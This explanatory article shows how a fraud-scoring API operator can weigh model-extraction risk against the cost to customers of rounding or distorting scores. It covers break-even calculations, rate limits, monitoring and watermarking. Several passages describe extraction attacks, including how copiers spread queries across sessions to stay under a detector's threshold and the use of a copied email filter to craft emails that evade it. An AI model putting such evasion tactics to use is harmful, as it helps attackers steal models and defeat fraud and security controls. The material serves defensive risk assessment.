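To show that a defence harms only attackers, an operator has to identify something that customers have and copiers lack. The preserved top label doesn't qualify, because copiers receive it too, and customers who need only the label could do without scores. Altering scores only for suspected accounts is more promising, but the claim then depends on how reliably the operator can identify copiers. Outcomes, such as whether a transaction proved fraudulent, also qualify in principle, though the operator would have to show that its customers collect enough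 of them before the defence's settings change.

Unless customers can undo a distortion more easily than a copier can, a reversible distortion gives little lasting protection, and an irreversible one deprives customers of information. The loss may even hurt customers more than the copier, who can ignore the distorted scores and send more queries for labels. A bank that uses only the labels loses $860 on the 10,215 payments if each is $400, and $11,441 if each is $2,000.

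## How an operator can weigh copying risk against the cost to customers

If an operator rounds its fraud scores to one decimal, the bank with $400 payments loses about 2.3 cents per payment because it approves some that it should decline. Whether rounding is worth that loss depends on how likely someone is to copy the model, how much a copy would cost the operator, and whether rounding would prevent the copying or only delay it. To compare the copying risk with the bank's loss, the operator has to express both in money, starting by identifying who could copy the model.

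### Who can query the model

The operator should list everyone who can send a payment through the model and note what each sees. Someone paying at a checkout learns only whether the payment went through. A merchant with a self-service account may get a label and a score, and a contracted bank may get explanations too. The list should also include resellers, trial accounts and employees who can read the logs.

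An operator should remove scores that customers don't need before it considers distorting the rest, because removing them does not harm customers. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who find class scores in logs or API responses even though the system doesn't need to expose them.

### The loss the operator fears

A copied model can cost the operator sales, help fraudsters evade detection or leak training data. Each loss needs a different estimate, and changing the scores doesn't reduce all three equally.

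To estimate lost sales, the operator can start with the revenue a rival could take. A rival needs a surrogate accurate enough to sell, so a defence that makes the surrogate somewhat less accurate may still reduce the loss.

Losses from evasion are harder to estimate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of machine-learning attacks that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes a 2019 example in which researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of ProofPoint's email filter and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the live filter missed. But *ATLAS* also describes an exercise in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. They knew which features it used but had no access to its internals, and most of their modified malware got through. Preventing a copy would therefore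 avoid only part of these losses.

If the operator is worried about exposing training data, altering scores may be the wrong remedy. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* warns that attackers could use confidence scores to reconstruct sensitive training data, but NIST points out that attackers can also use labels alone to test whether a particular record was in that data. Differential privacy addresses this risk directly by limiting what a model can reveal about any one record, though it usually makes the model less accurate. According to NIST, it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction.

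### What customers do with the scores

The operator then has to ask its customers how they use the scores. It needs to know:

- at which scores they decline, review or authenticate a payment, and how those thresholds vary with the amount
- whether they rank payments, forecast losses or feed the score into a model of their own
- which fields of the reply their software reads
- how soon they learn which payments were fraudulent, and whether they recalibrate

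A bank may refuse to disclose its thresholds because they would help fraudsters. The operator can instead send the bank a file of past payments with the altered scores and ask what its decisions would have cost. This also helps a bank whose own fraud model uses the score in ways its team cannot easily describe.

### Measuring the cost to customers

The operator needs past payments with known outcomes that it did not use to train the model. For each payment, it should calculate the clean score and the score the defence would return, then compare the two sets of scores on several measures. The table shows this comparison for the 10,215 payments of $400 from the recalibration example. The third column gives the average returned score for payments with clean scores below 5%; 0.063% of these payments are fraudulent. The last two columns give the added cost per payment for a bank that uses the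 scores as returned and for one that has recalibrated them perfectly.

| Returned scores | Log loss | Average low score | AUROC | Cost at face value | Cost after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0042 | 0.063% | 0.95 | $0 | $0 |
| Rounded to three decimals | infinite | 0.053% | 0.95 | $0 | $0 |
| Rounded to one decimal | infinite | 0% | 0.71 | $0.023 | $0.023 |
| Five-point shift towards 50% | 0.054 | 5.1% | 0.95 | $14.73 | $0 |
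| Reverse sigmoid, default settings | 0.24 | 21.3% | 0.40 | $14.73 | $0.084 |
| Labels only | infinite | 0% | 0.63 | $0.084 | $0.084 |

An operator that checked only AUROC would approve the five-point shift, even though it makes the bank decline every payment. Checking only log loss would lead the operator to reject three-decimal rounding, which changes none of the bank's decisions. But log loss does detect the scores of zero, and a loss forecast based on the average score of low-scoring payments would be 16% too low.

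The operator should repeat the calculation for each customer's mix of payments. If all the payments were $2,000, rounding scores to one decimal place would cost about 78 cents per payment instead of 2.3 cents.

In a small sample, a defence that costs money can appear to save it. Among the 10,215 payments, rounding scores to one decimal changes the decision on 100, of which four are fraudulent on average. Rounding appears to cost the bank $1,110 if six happen to be fraudulent, but to save it $630 if only two are. With 10 million payments, the standard error falls to about 11% of the true cost. An operator with less data can use the clean scores as fraud probabilities for the payments whose decisions change, provided it has checked that the scores are calibrated in that range.

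### Measuring how well a copier does

The operator should next attack its own model, with and without the defence, and plot the quality of the copy against the number of queries. The attacks should include training on the returned scores, trying to undo the distortion, and using only labels. The plot should show the best copy that any of these attacks produces at each number of queries.

The test has to include an attacker who trains a copy using only the top labels, because a defence that preserves those labels can't make the best copy worse than that one. If the label-only copy is nearly as good as a copy trained on clean scores, no amount of distortion to the scores will help much.

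Fraud models may be easier to protect from copying than image classifiers. Only five of the 10,215 payments have the label "fraud", so a copier who sends realistic payments and reads only the labels learns little about scores near 3.45%. The operator has to run its own tests to find out how much this protects its model.

The operator should also judge a copy by what its likely attacker wants from it. In *Model Privacy*, Wang and colleagues point out that an operator may judge a copy over all possible inputs while the attacker cares about only one region of them. A defence can then look strong even though the attacker has succeeded. If the likely attacker is a rival, the operator could measure the copy's accuracy or the error in its scores. If it is a fraudster, the operator could measure how many of the payments that pass the copy also pass the original model at a customer's threshold.

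The range of query numbers should start low. In the *Model Privacy* experiments, an attacker copying undefended classifiers based on language models reached similar accuracy with only 5% as many queries as there were examples in the original training sample.

Even a careful test covers only known attacks. In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no one has established the minimum number of queries needed to copy a model. NIST describes a history of evasion defences that did well against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and recommends testing against attackers who adapt to the defence.

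### The break-even rule

The operator can now compare the two sides. Let N be the number of decisions customers make in a year, c the average added cost per decision, L the loss from a theft, and p₀ and p₁ the yearly probability of theft without and with the defence. The defence is worth adopting if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > N × c

Suppose customers make decisions on 10 million payments a year and the defence adds $0.01 to the average cost of each, or $100,000 a year in total. If a theft of the model would cost $5 million, the defence has to reduce the yearly probability of theft by more than 2 percentage points to be worth its cost.

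A bank that wrongly declines a $400 payment with a 0.01% chance of fraud loses $14.96, so even one such mistake in about 1,500 payments costs an average of one cent per payment.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost to customers | Required fall in theft probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 2 points |
| Theft costs $20 million | $100,000 | 0.5 points |
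| Theft costs $1 million | $100,000 | 10 points |
| 1 million payments | $10,000 | 0.2 points |
| One-decimal rounding, $0.023 per payment | $235,000 | 4.7 points |
| Labels only, $0.084 per payment | $842,000 | 16.8 points |
| Five-point shift at face value, $14.73 per payment | $147 million | Impossible |

The defence can be justified only if the required fall in the probability of theft is no larger than the probability itself. An operator that puts this probability at 1% a year could not justify the $100,000 cost even if the defence stopped every copier.

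The fall in probability is the least reliable of the four estimates. The operator knows the number of payments from its billing records and can measure the cost per decision. It has to judge the loss from a theft, but can base that judgement partly on revenue and past fraud losses. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the dangers of copied models with a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, but an operator can infer very little from that case about what a copy of its fraud scorer would cost.

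There is hardly any data on the probability of theft. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, rates the maturity of model extraction as "realized", while ATLAS rates some other techniques as only "feasible" or "demonstrated". A fraud vendor can't use such a rating to estimate how often to expect an attempt.

An estimate of the probability of theft is easier to question when it is split into the chance of an attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If there is a 5% chance that someone tries to copy the model in a given year, and the defence cuts the chance of success from 90% to 60%, the probability of theft falls by 1.5 points. If the chance of an attempt is 10%, it falls by 3 points. In the original example, a 3-point reduction justifies the defence but a 1.5-point reduction does not, and few operators could say whether 5% or 10% is closer to the truth.

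The operator can use the surrogate tests only to estimate the chance that copying succeeds, and the tests can overstate how much a defence helps. With labels alone, the CIFAR-10 copier needed 19,200 queries instead of 4,800. At one cent per query, that raises the copier's bill from $48 to $192, which won't deter anyone who hopes to take $5 million in sales. The extra queries matter more if the operator also limits how many the copier can send.

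A defence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the theft, because a poorer copy may do less damage. With L₀ and L₁ for the loss without and with the defence, the rule becomes

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ > N × c

If the probability stays at 10% but a poorer copy would take $3 million in sales instead of $5 million, the expected saving is $200,000, twice the cost in the example.

An operator weighing a defence against copying can count its customers' costs as if it paid them itself. If it ignored those costs, it would adopt almost any defence, since it would keep the benefit while its customers paid for the wrong decisions the defence caused. Some customers would then switch to another vendor, and the operator could lose more revenue than the defence protected.

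### Alternatives that leave the scores alone

To judge the defence fairly, the operator has to compare it with the best other protection available, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. If the yearly probability of theft is 6%, a defence that halves it lowers it by 3 percentage points. If identity checks on new accounts have already reduced the probability to 3%, the same defence lowers it by only 1.5 points, less than the 2 points required.

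Security organisations differ on how much to rely on less detailed scores. *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, an older copy of the ATLAS data published by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, says that "decreasing the fidelity of model outputs" can make it harder to extract information about a model and to refine attacks on it. Under the heading "Passive AI Output Obfuscation", PromptRiskDB lists four ways to do this, which are showing fewer results, using less specific classes, adding noise through randomised smoothing, and reducing the precision of numbers. In a fraud API, less specific classes could mean returning "fraud" for both a stolen card and a false dispute.

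NIST lists three mitigations against extraction: query limits, detection of suspicious queries, and designs that resist side channels (leaks such as a chip's electromagnetic signals). Its list doesn't include rounding or withholding scores, and it adds that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around all three mitigations. In *Input threats*, OWASP, an open community for software security, lists "obscure confidence" alongside monitoring, rate limits and access control. It warns that such controls don't help when the attacker can use the same or a similar model for the attack. Neither organisation says how many decimals an operator should return or how much the change will harm its customers.

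**Authentication** ties each query to a customer the operator has identified. It stops casual copying and makes the other measures possible, since a limit per customer does little if anyone can open another account. However, identities are often cheap to obtain. The campaigns to copy Claude that Anthropic reported used so many accounts that they averaged only about 670 interactions on each. A business registration check would make that many accounts much more expensive, but it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a merchant's login.

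Rate limits work best on small accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, copying the multi-class logistic regression from labels would take 26 days, while copying it from scores would use only a few hours' worth of the allowance. The limit therefore delays copying much more when scores are also withheld. But a bank with 10 million payments a year sends about 27,000 queries a day, and a limit high enough for that traffic would let a copier with the same kind of account copy the model from labels in a day.

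Query monitoring leaves honest customers' scores unchanged unless it flags those customers by mistake. In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues explain that heavy legitimate use can look like copying spread over many accounts, so providers set their detectors cautiously and miss some copiers. Because copiers are rare, many of the flagged accounts can still be honest. Suppose five of an operator's 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, and the monitor catches four of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 104 accounts, and about 100 of them are honest.

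Copiers can also avoid detection by spreading their queries across sessions. The detector in *Let Them Steal* gives each query a suspicion score that rises with its length, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of queries in the session. At the paper's settings, and with an expected total of 1,000 queries, about 143 long queries containing such words in one session would trigger the defence. A copier who divided the 1,000 queries equally among eight sessions would stay just below the threshold. *Let Them Steal* acknowledges that splitting queries this way delays detection.

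Once the detector flags possible copying, *Let Them Steal* leaves the answers intact and adds references to obscure facts, so that the copier wastes queries on them. This reduced the surrogate's agreement with the original model by 6.2% on average without making the answers less accurate for honest users. The method requires the copier to base new queries on the text of earlier replies, and a fraud score contains no text in which to plant references.

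**Proof of work** makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before the API answers. *Let Them Steal* lists it among the defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users. For example, if each puzzle takes a tenth of a second, a copier needs 43 minutes of computing for 26,000 queries, while the bank needs 278 hours a year for its 10 million payments. Each puzzle also takes up roughly all the time the bank has for a real-time decision. The operator could give harder puzzles only to suspicious accounts, but the defence would then depend on how well its monitoring identifies them.

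**Watermarking** helps the operator prove that someone else's model is a copy. For example, the operator could return slightly unusual scores for a few secret combinations of payment details and later check whether the suspected copy reproduces them. Customers hardly notice because so few answers change. However, Oliynyk and colleagues class watermarking and monitoring as reactive measures, which detect an attack without preventing it. The operator must also be able to query the suspected copy, which is realistic if a rival sells access to it, but a fraudster will keep the copy private.

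Contracts can forbid customers from sharing the scores or training models on them, and can allow audits and penalties. They are useful against a rival that is a registered company with assets to lose, and a watermark could provide evidence for a claim. They are unlikely to deter a fraudster who signed up under a false name. An operator can't easily measure how many thefts its contracts prevent, because customers who decide not to copy the model don't report that decision.

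### Full scores for trusted customers

An operator can also give contracted customers full scores and everyone else coarse ones. Suppose contracted banks send 9.5 million of the 10 million payments. If the operator rounds scores to one decimal only for the other 500,000, at a cost of 2.3 cents per payment, the yearly cost falls from $235,000 to about $11,700. With a $5 million loss from theft, the rounding then breaks even if it lowers the probability of theft by only about 0.23 percentage points.

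The real cost could be even lower if most public accounts belong to small merchants. In the five-payment example, rounding scores to one decimal changed no decisions on $60 payments. An operator can choose how coarse to make the public scores based on the payments its public customers handle, whereas a single format for everyone also has to suit the largest bank.

Tiers protect the model only if copiers can't get into the trusted tier. A patient rival could run a genuine business and sign a contract, and a thief could use a bank's stolen login. A bank might also show full scores to its own merchants, which would make them public again. The operator therefore still needs authentication and contract terms for trusted customers, and should monitor their accounts. Tiers may also be unfair to a small merchant that has done nothing to earn less trust than a bank.

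### Introducing a defence

Customers need notice before their scores change. The notice should give the date, the fields affected, the largest possible change and the effect on scores near typical thresholds. If the change is rounding, a copier could learn everything in the notice from the first few replies. If it is a hidden distortion, the operator has to decide how much to disclose, but customers who don't know their scores have changed can't recalibrate them.

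Each reply should include the score's version number. A bank can then keep separate thresholds and recalibration data for each version and avoid training a model on a mixture of old and new scores. The operator should keep the old version available until customers have seen enough outcomes to adjust, which can take months in card fraud. A copier can also use the old version during that time, so the operator may want to offer it only to contracted customers.

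In a parallel run, the operator calculates the undistorted and distorted scores for the same live payments, which shows the effect before anyone acts on the distorted ones. It is safer to keep the results internal and tell each customer how many of its decisions would change. If every account received both scores, a copier would get the undistorted ones and thousands of examples from which to learn how to reverse the distortion.

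After the switch, customers need alarms that work without knowing which payments were fraudulent. The simplest tracks the share of payments that score above each threshold. With clean scores, the bank in the example declines about 1.1% of its $400 payments, or roughly 308 of 27,000 a day. One-decimal rounding would reduce the daily count to about 40, while random variation rarely changes it by more than 50. The alarm would go off on the first day, weeks before the missed frauds led to chargebacks.

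If the operator distorts scores only for suspected accounts, it also needs an appeal process. Wang and colleagues argue in *Caliber* that operators can flag accounts more readily when a mistake leads to noisy scores instead of a ban. For a bank with a low threshold, though, the noise can be worse than a ban, because a banned bank at least knows it has to use another system. At the *Caliber* setting discussed earlier, wrong declines would cost a bank with 27,000 very safe payments a day about $60,000 daily.

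False scores do too much harm to honest customers for an appeal to take weeks. The operator should give customers a contact who can restore clean scores within hours, and then resend the correct scores for the affected payments. It also has to decide whether to tell accounts that it has flagged them, since doing so warns copiers but keeping quiet leaves honest customers acting on false scores. For contracted banks, the operator could avoid this dilemma by promising to phone before it changes their scores.

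### Bank supervisors' guidance on vendor models

A US bank that buys fraud scores may have to account for how it checks them. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, which supervise banks, issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The new guidance replaces guidance from 2011 and will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* advises smaller banks to consider whether the number or complexity of their models makes the guidance relevant to them.

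Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026) says the guidance's section on vendor and other third-party products covers their validation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendor models as streamlined compared with the old guidance. Patomak notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud scorer but may not cover a language model that classifies payment messages.

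The guidance is not enforceable, and the supervisors say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. A bank that validated a vendor's clean scores and then unknowingly received distorted ones would be relying on a validation that no longer applied. A bank therefore has good reason to ask for a contract that provides version numbers and advance notice of any change to how the vendor returns scores, and to repeat its checks after each change.
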